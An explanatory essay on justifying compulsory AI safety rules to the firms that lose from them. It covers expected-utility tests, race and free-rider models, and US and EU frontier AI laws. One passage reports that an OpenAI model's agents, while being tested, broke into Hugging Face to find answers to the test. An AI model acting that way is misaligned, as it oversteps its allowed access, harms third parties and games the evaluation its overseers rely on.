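# Can compulsory AI safety rules be justified to the firms that lose from them?

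## What does it mean for a rule to benefit every firm in expectation while some lose?

Compulsory AI safety rules are legal duties on companies that develop advanced AI systems, meant to lower the chance that those systems cause serious harm. Compliance takes money and time, and the burden rarely falls evenly on competitors. One defence of such rules is that they serve the companies' own interests. An accident at one developer can damage all of them, so each may do better on average under a rule that makes accidents rarer. But a firm can have good reason to welcome a rule when a legislature adopts it and still end up worse off than it would have been without the rule. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have studied this difference between expected and actual outcomes for decades, mostly in contexts other than AI.

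Three kinds of rule recur in the debate. The first requires developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before releasing it. A bad result can mean more work and a later launch. The second requires them to tell a regulator, and sometimes their competitors, when a system has caused serious harm or come close to it. The third requires them to notify an authority when they train a model using more than a set amount of computing power, which is a rough sign of how capable the model will be. AI laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 contain versions of all three. Testing mainly takes time, while the two kinds of report reveal information about a firm's mistakes or plans.

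### The Pareto and Kaldor–Hicks tests

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The economist John Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, held that such a change is a gain in efficiency from any point of view, because approving it does not require weighing one person's satisfaction against another's. The idea appeals to anyone defending a rule to the firms it binds, because a firm that is no worse off has no complaint about its own position.

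Under uncertainty, there are two kinds of Pareto improvement. A change is an ex ante Pareto improvement if, before the outcome is known, it raises at least one party's expected payoff and lowers nobody's. A party's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A change is an ex post Pareto improvement if, once the outcome is known, nobody is worse off than they would have been without it.

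A policy can benefit everyone in expectation and still leave someone worse off, even when nobody disputes the odds. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, imagine a society of two people choosing between two policies. The first gives each person 400 units of well-being for certain. The second gives 900 units to one of them and nothing to the other, and each is equally likely to get the 900. The second policy has an expected value of 450 for each person, so both prefer it, and ex ante it is a Pareto improvement on the first. But one of them will end up with nothing instead of 400, and the other with 900 instead of 400, so ex post neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other.

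Adler and Sanchirico warn that both the ex ante and ex post tests can be applied when the choice is made, even though the term "ex post" suggests waiting for events. A legislator can apply the ex post test by going through the possible results in advance and checking whether anyone is worse off in each. So when a rule fails that test, the legislator can usually foresee that somebody will lose, even if nobody can yet name the loser.

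Most reforms fail both versions, so Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker standard in 1939. A Kaldor–Hicks improvement is a change whose winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on grain imports. Repeal hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought it enough to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the landowners. He considered whether to compensate them a political question on which an economist had no special authority. Critics of the test mostly object that the losers may never be compensated.

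### Four labs and a testing rule

A numerical example shows how the tests apply to an AI rule. Four labs develop similar systems. Without a rule, there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs each lab 100 units. A compulsory testing rule cuts that chance to 2%, and complying costs each lab 2 units. The rule also always delays exactly one lab's release, which costs that lab another 12 units. Each lab is equally likely to be the one delayed, whether or not an accident is going to happen.

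Without the rule, each lab faces an expected loss of 10. With it, the expected loss is 7, made up of 2 from accidents, 2 from testing and 3 from the one-in-four chance of a delay. Each of the four labs therefore gains 3 in expectation, so the rule is an ex ante Pareto improvement. This calculation assumes that a payoff of 100 matters exactly a hundred times as much as a payoff of 1. A moderately cautious lab, which minds one large loss more than several small ones with the same total, would value the rule at more than 3.

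No lab ever ends up with exactly the expected gain of 3. In 8% of cases, the rule prevents an accident. The delayed lab then loses 14 but avoids a loss of 100, which leaves it 86 ahead, while the other three are 98 ahead. In the other 92%, the rule makes no difference to whether an accident happens, because either there would have been none anyway (90%) or there is one despite the rule (2%). The delayed lab is then 14 behind and the others are 2 behind. Weighted by their probabilities, these results average out to a gain of 3 per lab.

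By far the most likely result is that all four labs end up worse off than they would have been without the rule, one of them by much more than the rest, so the phrase "some firms lose" is an understatement. Together the labs are 20 behind, and none of them has gained anything it could use to compensate the others. They could share the loss from the delay, leaving each of them 5 behind, but they could not eliminate it. People outside the labs would presumably also gain from fewer accidents, which strengthens the case for the rule but doesn't show that the labs themselves gain.

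The Kaldor–Hicks and Pareto tests can give different results at an intermediate stage, when everyone knows which lab the rule has delayed but nobody knows whether an accident was coming. The delayed lab's expected payoff is 8 − 2 − 12, a loss of 6. The other three labs each expect to gain 6, or 18 in total, so they could pay the delayed lab 6 and keep 12. If they pay, nobody's expected payoff has fallen. If they don't, the rule is still a Kaldor–Hicks improvement but no longer a Pareto improvement, even in expectation.

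*The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) argues that a person's prospects, on which the principle depends, can vary with how that person is picked out. In the four-lab case, a lab picked out by name has an expected gain of 3, but the same lab picked out as "the lab that the rule will delay" faces a loss of 6, although nobody can tell on the day of adoption which lab fits that description. The paper concludes that Pareto superiority gives inconsistent results without some limit on acceptable descriptions. The claim that every firm gains in expectation is about firms picked out by name, and a critic may fairly reply that one of them will certainly fit the other description.

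Governments already run policies with this structure. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, lists random tax audits, calls for jury service and the Vietnam War draft lottery among American policies that treat people equally beforehand and unequally afterwards. Manski reads them as a sign that society is somewhat willing to accept such treatment, but notes that democracies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards as well. The delay in the four-lab case works like a draft lottery in which each lab has a one-in-four chance of being picked, though real delays are unlikely to give every lab the same chance.

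### Why a firm that gained may think it lost

If the rule averts an accident, each of the three undelayed labs is 98 better off than it would have been without the rule, because it spends 2 on testing and avoids a loss of 100. But its accounts show only the 2, as they would if no accident had been coming, so its managers cannot use them to show that the rule prevented a loss.

No one can observe both how a firm fares under a rule and how it would have fared without it. The same problem arises in medical trials, where *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) defines a treatment as harmful to a patient when the result is worse than it would have been without the treatment. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) gives the example of a website where 50% of users click under each of two designs. The new design may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have won over half the users and driven away the other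 half. Kallus proves that, except in degenerate cases, even unlimited experimental data cannot determine how many people a change made worse off, only upper and lower bounds on that number.

The same bounds apply to the four labs, and they reveal an assumption in the example. The figures of 10% and 2% imply that the rule averts an accident in exactly 8% of cases only if the rule never causes an accident that would not otherwise have happened. If it sometimes did, say because the tests were themselves dangerous, Kallus's formula would cap the share of such cases at 2%. At that cap, the rule would avert an accident in 10% of cases and cause one in 2%, and each lab would still gain 3 in expectation. But a few labs would have a far worse grievance, because the rule alone would have caused them a loss of 102 or 114. The expected gain is the same whether or not the rule causes accidents, so it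 cannot show which is true.

The economist Alex Tabarrok describes the political side of the problem in *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about preparing for pandemics. The more people believe a warning and act on it, the less credit they get later, because those inconvenienced by early measures that stopped an outbreak may doubt there was ever a threat. Tabarrok reports that a critic cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. It never came partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting substances.

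A regulator should not rely too heavily on this point. If no accident has happened under the rule, the chance that the rule averted one is 8 in 98, or about 8%. An undelayed lab that reasons correctly should then estimate its expected gain at about 6, because even a small chance of having avoided a loss of 100 outweighs the cost of testing. The delayed lab should estimate an expected loss of about 6. Its belief that it lost may therefore be sound, and the absence of an accident is weak evidence against it. The undelayed labs are the ones likely to misjudge their position, if they look only at their accounts.

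### Three baselines for losing

Whether a firm has lost depends on the baseline with which we compare its position under the rule. *Reference Point Effects*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides on how people judge gains and losses, lists three candidates: what you currently have, what you get if you do nothing, and what you expect. For a firm under a new rule, these are its position before the rule, its position in the same circumstances without the rule, and the position it expected to be in. These baselines give very different answers for the four labs.

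| What happens | Lab | Against its position before the rule | Against the same circumstances without the rule | Against what it expected under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule averts an accident (8%) | Delayed | −14 | +86 | −7 |
| | Not delayed | −2 | +98 | +5 |
| No accident either way (90%) | Delayed | −14 | −14 | −7 |
| | Not delayed | −2 | −2 | +5 |
| Accident despite the rule (2%) | Delayed | −114 | −14 | −107 |
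| | Not delayed | −102 | −2 | −95 |

Compared with its position before the rule, every lab is worse off in every case. A firm can work out this baseline from its own accounts, but using it means blaming the rule for everything that has happened since. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, gives the example of a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, even though the treatment helped. In another case, someone pushes you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee. You were unhurt before the push, but it saved your life. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant, as a medical trial does by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. For the labs, the external factor is the danger of an accident, which existed before the rule even though it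 had not yet caused any losses.

The comparison with the same circumstances without the rule meets that demand, and the definition of an ex post Pareto improvement already uses it. But "without the rule" must be specified carefully. Immerman discusses a man who chokes someone and would otherwise have done something far worse. The victim is better off than if the man had done the worse thing, but it would be absurd to conclude that the choking did no harm. Immerman's remedy is to compare the injury with a neutral alternative instead of a greater injury. Similarly, suppose that a legislature would have passed a much harsher AI law if it had not passed this one. Every firm is better off than under the harsher law, but if that were the comparison, a government could make almost any burden look like a favour by threatening a bigger one. The fair comparison is with no compulsory rule on the matter,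 including whatever firms would have done voluntarily. If a lab would have run half of the tests anyway, the rule adds only the other half to its work.

A firm may also feel aggrieved because it did worse than it expected. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes that people feel gains and losses relative to what they recently and rationally expected. The theory is about people, but managers and investors also plan around forecasts. If we simplify the theory by treating the average outcome as each lab's forecast, each lab expected to be 7 down under the rule. Unless there is an accident, the three undelayed labs do 5 better than that and the delayed lab does 7 worse. Of the three baselines, only this one usually produces one loser and three winners, and it is probably behind much of the talk of a rule's "losers". It also depends on when the forecast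 was made. A lab that formed its expectations before anyone proposed the rule expected to be 10 down, so a delay leaves it 4 worse than it expected instead of 7. A lab that never believed in the danger expected to lose nothing, so it will feel even the testing bill as a loss.

A rule has made a firm worse off if the firm does worse than it would have done with no rule, though nobody can observe how it would have done. It can still matter that a firm did worse than it forecast, for instance if it built a data centre in reliance on the old law. But that is an argument about reliance and needs its own defence.

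### Justification, reasons and money

Suppose the delayed lab complains, correctly, that no accident was coming and that the rule left it 14 worse off. It could be arguing that the legislature should never have adopted the rule. The reply depends on what the legislature could know at the time and on whose interests count. One lab's loss does not refute that reply, because anyone who did the calculation knew that such a loss was likely.

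The lab that ended up 14 behind might accept that the rule was sound and still ask why it in particular should bear the delay. The fact that every lab expected to gain 3 may not satisfy it, even if that answer satisfies the other three. Philosophers disagree about whether a justification has to address people's prospects or the losses that somebody will foreseeably suffer.

The lab might instead want compensation, which Hicks treated as a separate question from whether a reform is worthwhile. Hicks observed that every simple economic reform inflicts a loss on someone, and that because reformers have usually pushed their measures through without compensation, "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". Yet Hicks saw no general principle that losers must be compensated, and treated each case as a question of distribution on which interests are bound to conflict. A legislature might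 owe the delayed lab no money but still owe it an explanation of why its release had to wait. It might also pay the lab its 12 in full and still have to explain why the delay fell on that lab.

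## Why would firms gain from a rule that binds them, and why must it be compulsory?

In the four-lab example, each lab expects to be 3 units better off if all of them test, but without a law they may still not test. A lab that decides for itself considers only what it would gain from its own testing, given what the others do, and it can lose by testing even when all the labs would benefit if they all tested. This can happen because labs compete to release first, because an accident at one lab hurts the rest, or because each lab wants to read the others' incident reports but would rather not write its own. In each case the labs could promise one another to behave better, but each would then have a reason to break the promise.

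### The race to release

Suppose two labs compete for customers worth 40 units in total. A lab that skips testing while its rival tests will release first and win all the customers. If both test or both skip, they share the customers equally. Skipping also exposes a lab to a 10% chance of an accident that costs it 100, which is an expected loss of 10. A lab's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
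|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 20 | 0 |
| Lab skips | 30 | 10 |

Whatever its rival does, a lab gets 10 more by skipping. So both skip, and each gets 10 instead of the 20 it would get if neither skipped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each party separately leaves both worse off. This happens even if neither lab is reckless or misinformed, because the figures already include the full expected cost of each lab's own accidents.

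A promise to test doesn't change the labs' payoffs. A lab that trusts its rival to test can get 30 by skipping the tests itself, and a lab that distrusts its rival has to skip them to avoid ending up with nothing. A law can change the payoffs by fining labs that skip. If the regulator catches every offender and the fine is more than 10, both labs will test. Each will then be 10 better off than if both had skipped, and neither will pay the fine. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine has to exceed 20.

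Voluntary promises might hold because labs release models repeatedly. If a lab cheats this year, its rivals may cheat next year, and a patient lab might decide that a gain of 10 isn't worth that. But rivals can retaliate only against cheating they can see, and a lab has little to fear from retaliation if it thinks an early lead could settle the whole race.

Researchers modelled such races before today's systems existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that each choose how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, the danger can increase with more teams or more hostility between them, and it also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that those who ignore precautions win when the prize is close, but that regulating under all conditions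 can hold back risk-taking that would benefit society. These models are now mainly of historical interest, since nobody fitted them to the behaviour of real frontier labs.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a sensible way to avoid being the only lab that tests, but if every lab reserved the same right, one lab's release of such a system could free all the others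 to relax their requirements.

Labs do sometimes slow down alone, despite the pressure to race. 80,000 Hours describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as later writing that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as the race argument predicts for a lab that slows down alone.

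### One lab's accident, every lab's loss

Labs can have a reason to skimp on safety even if they don't compete. In the four-lab example, suppose each lab's testing accounts for a quarter of the fall in risk from 10% to 2%. A lab that tests saves itself 2 and the other three labs 6 in total. Testing costs it 5 on average, including the possible delay. Its own testing therefore leaves it 3 worse off, but if all four labs test, each is 3 better off than if none did.

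Suppose that all four promise to test and one drops out. It still gets 6 from the others' testing and pays nothing, so it is 3 better off than if it had kept its word. The three remaining labs gain only 1 each. If a second lab drops out, the remaining two each receive 4 in reduced risk and pay 5, which leaves them worse off than if nobody had promised anything. A compulsory rule prevents this by requiring all four to test.

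It's harder to say how much real labs stand to lose from one another's accidents. The most discussed case of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that the model's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of answers to the test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called the economic damage minimal but argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that the labs share a danger, but not that OpenAI's accident cost the others money.

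A rival's accident could cost a lab money if the government reacts with new regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about cybersecurity had pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's. A lab might reasonably prefer a predictable rule to whatever an alarmed government invents after an accident. But the loss of 100 for each lab in the four-lab example is an assumption, and if the true loss were much smaller, the mutual gain would disappear.

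### Reports that every lab wants to read

Suppose each of the four labs has one near-accident a year. A report on it is worth 4 to each of the other labs, because they can fix the same weakness. The reporting lab loses 5 through bad publicity, legal exposure and disclosed technical detail. If all four report, each lab gains 12 from the others' reports and loses 5 from its own, so it is 7 ahead. But a lab learns nothing from its own report, so it would be 12 ahead if it didn't report while the others did.

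A promise to report incidents is especially fragile because rivals may not be able to tell when a lab breaks it. They can see an early release, but a lab that reports nothing may have had no incidents. The most honest lab also looks the most accident-prone. A legal duty helps by threatening penalties for concealment and by making reports routine, so that filing one no longer singles a lab out. The regulator still needs a way to discover concealed incidents.

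Amodei's September essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), welcomes both commitments but thinks the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. If that is right, companies have already begun to limit their voluntary openness where it conflicts with their commercial interests.

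### A model in which both firms gain

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, prove that a rule can raise the payoff of both firms it binds. In their model, a "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI system and a "specialist" then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The generalist brings the system from a safety level of 0 to β₀, and the specialist brings it to a final level of β₁. Customers pay for safety, so revenue rises with β₁. The generalist receives a share δ of that revenue, between 0 and 1, and the specialist receives the rest. Their payoffs are:

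Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The revenue from each unit of safety is r, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each firm. Costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a floor, or minimum safety level, for either firm or both.

In Laufer and colleagues' main example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The first two rows of this table give the paper's own results, and the other rows apply its formulas at the same equal split.

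| Situation | Level the generalist reaches | Final level | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Promise of 0.5 and 1, which the specialist breaks | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floors of 0.75 and 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

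Without a rule, both firms invest too little in safety, because a firm that pays for an extra unit of safety keeps only half of the revenue it brings in. Safety floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist quadruple each firm's costs, from 0.0625 to 0.25. But they also double its revenue, from 0.25 to 0.5, so each firm's payoff rises by a third.

The firms cannot reach this outcome through promises alone. Once the generalist has invested up to 0.5, the specialist does best by stopping at 0.75, which leaves the generalist with less than it would have without a deal. A generalist that foresees this will go back to investing 0.25. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise credible by removing the option of breaking it. They say both firms would be willing to pay for such a device, and suggest that this may be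 why some companies openly ask for regulation.

A badly placed rule can lower safety and hurt the firm it binds. If only the specialist faces a safety floor, set at 0.49, the generalist can do no safety work and leave it all to the specialist. Final safety then falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, and the specialist loses 97% of its payoff. In Laufer and colleagues' version of this case, the firms choose a new revenue split that maximises their combined payoff. The generalist gets almost 88% of the revenue and a payoff of about 0.37, while the specialist's payoff is exactly zero by the formulas. A real specialist would be unlikely to agree to that, but in their simulations the rule also lowered safety under three other standard models of bargaining.

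Their Theorem 3.2 extends the good result beyond the example to any version of this game with safety as the only attribute, squared costs and a fixed split that gives both firms something. In any such game, both firms gain if the generalist's floor is some small amount ε above the level it would have reached without a rule, and the specialist's floor is 2ε above its own no-rule level. The generalist gains δrε − c₀ε² and the specialist gains (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε². Both gains are positive when ε is small enough, because ε² shrinks faster than ε.

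The theorem guarantees only that some mild rule would benefit both firms, not that a particular rule would. The floors of 0.5 and 1 correspond to an ε of 0.25. The gain disappears at an ε of 0.5 (the last row of the table), and any stricter rule leaves both firms worse off than no rule. Unequal revenue splits further narrow the range of rules that benefit both firms. If the specialist kept only 10% of the revenue, an ε of 0.25 would cut its payoff from 0.0475 to 0.01 while raising the generalist's from 0.2475 to 0.41.

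The model also differs from the situation of competing labs. Its two firms are partners who share the revenue from one product, so neither can take the other's customers, and a proof about them doesn't establish that rivals gain. The model has no chance events, so when its rule benefits both firms, it does so for certain and neither is left with a loss. It therefore supports the claim that firms can gain from being bound, but the risk of losing has to come from the four-lab example. A floor brings in money in the model because customers pay for safety, and it would only add to costs if they didn't.

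Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that no firm ignores a floor. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In it, a regulator sets a minimum level of openness for general-purpose models, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A developer that stays below the minimum pays a fixed penalty, so it can choose to pay instead of complying. Without regulation, developers of stronger models tend to keep them closed, because they can earn more by charging for access. Whether a higher penalty or a higher minimum changes what a developer does depends on how good its model is to begin with. A developer with a strong model may choose to pay a penalty that would make a developer with a weak model comply, in which case the rule binds only some of the firms.

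### Why not a contract?

Firms that would gain from being bound could in principle sign a contract and let courts enforce it, but competition law makes this difficult for rival AI companies. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, if a court treated a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, the pause would be illegal per se, so the companies could not defend it by citing its benefits. The article discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the scheme commits its members.

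Even a lawful contract to test would bind only the labs that signed it, and each lab would do better not to sign while the others tested.

### Amodei's proposals of 2026

This point about unwilling firms is central to Amodei's case for legislation. In the September essay, he argued that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to slow development to a safer pace because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative. Because passing laws takes time, he wrote, companies should also set standards together in the meantime, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow the pace.

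Anthropic had already moved partway towards supporting compulsory rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company had mostly supported transparency laws until June 2026, when it proposed mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The proposal covered developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

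Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises in full:

- Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
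- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test and audit models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
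- The government could block the training or use of models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period fits the race argument most closely. AI systems now help build their successors, so a company that waited alone would be at a disadvantage to rivals that used their newest models immediately. The evaluators and the disclosure duty address hidden incidents.

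Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He describes a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-lab table, these gains in staff and customers add to the payoff from testing. If they added more than 10, no law would be needed. Amodei evidently doubts that they add enough, since he also writes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution.

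Companies that ask for regulation aren't necessarily seeking a mutual gain. Axios reported that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, broadly agreed on a framework that includes independent testing. One would expect this if Laufer and colleagues' model is right, but also if the rules favour established companies over newcomers, as The American Conservative alleges.

Some firms may oppose the rule only because they would rather let others bear the burden. Such firms still gain from a rule that binds everyone, themselves included. Others may think the danger is small. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei acknowledged that government action can coerce people who are sceptical of the risks, and that there is some chance they are right. A sceptical firm expects to lose from the rule, so the promise of mutual gain gives it no reason to comply.

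A compulsory rule may not change what companies do. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy. If labs can comply on paper without changing their behavior, they are still tempted to cut corners and must also pay for the paperwork.

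### What Anthropic did on its own

Along with the five principles, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News, the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if that work was not finished by January. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

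Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The delay may still be real. The same post notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its share offering, where a false statement would have legal consequences. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But rivals who cannot verify a delay have little reason to match it, and the same problem would arise if several labs promised to slow down together.

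The delay may also achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that suggests the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods have a larger effect in the group's model. If labs kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and with a wait of 60 to 90 days it would come about two months later.

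Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of figures come from one model, so they don't confirm each other.

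The figure of two or three days is low partly because Anthropic postponed one stage of training and carried on with other research, so it is not a measure of how little a company can achieve without a law. A law that required every lab to copy the six-week delay would bind unwilling labs, but they could still carry on with everything else, as Anthropic did.

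## Which AI firms lose under these rules, and what is the evidence?

In the four-lab example, chance alone decides which lab the rule delays. Under real laws, much of a firm's loss depends on factors it knows in advance, such as its revenue, the size of its training runs and how much of its business depends on one new model. The state laws enacted so far impose modest direct costs on the largest developers and very little on anyone else. Anthropic suffered the most conspicuous loss of 2026, which came from an order under export law rather than a safety statute.

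### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and impose their main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU AI Act sets a lower computing threshold and has no revenue test.

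| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
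| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of how it assessed the risk of catastrophe and what it found. The statute sets no pass mark for the assessment and gives California no power to block a model's release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an independent auditor, who checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. Both states shorten the reporting deadline to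 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. It must publish a basic report on each model, with details such as its languages and intended uses, and report critical incidents. But California's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under that clause.

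The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The difference in fines is much larger than it looks in the table. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The highest European fine for that company would be $1.5 billion. A fine deters a firm only if it is larger than what the firm gains by skipping the duty, so the American laws will cost the most for firms that comply with them, at least until a breach damages a firm in some other way.

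Congress has several bills before it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that the Frontier Act, introduced on July 23, was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December. The bill would require firms to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and undergo outside reviews. The office of its co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, said it would bring the three state laws under federal control. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

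### Who pays for testing and delay

Testing a model costs about the same whether it earns its developer a little or a lot. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat that model's safeguards before its launch. If such testing took 10,000 hours at $500 an hour, it would cost $5 million, which is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

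These figures overstate the rule's cost to a lab that would have tested anyway. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. For such a developer, the rule adds paperwork and an auditor, and removes the freedom to abandon its framework. A developer that had skimped on safety has to spend much more, as the legislature presumably intended.

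Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern ordinary AI products. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of complying with the EU's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and another €71,400 a year maintaining it. The upper setup estimate is a third of yearly revenue for a company that earns €1 million, and less than a tenth of one percent for a company that earns €500 million. Frontier testing has different costs, but they also take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

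Delay hurts a different set of firms. A company with a profitable search engine or cloud business can more easily wait a month than one whose income depends on its newest model, even if their revenues are equal. The leader in a close race also has more to lose from a month's wait than a lab that is a year behind. California's law need not delay a release beyond the time testing takes, because a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model. Federal vetting is slower. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, an executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though developers take part voluntarily.

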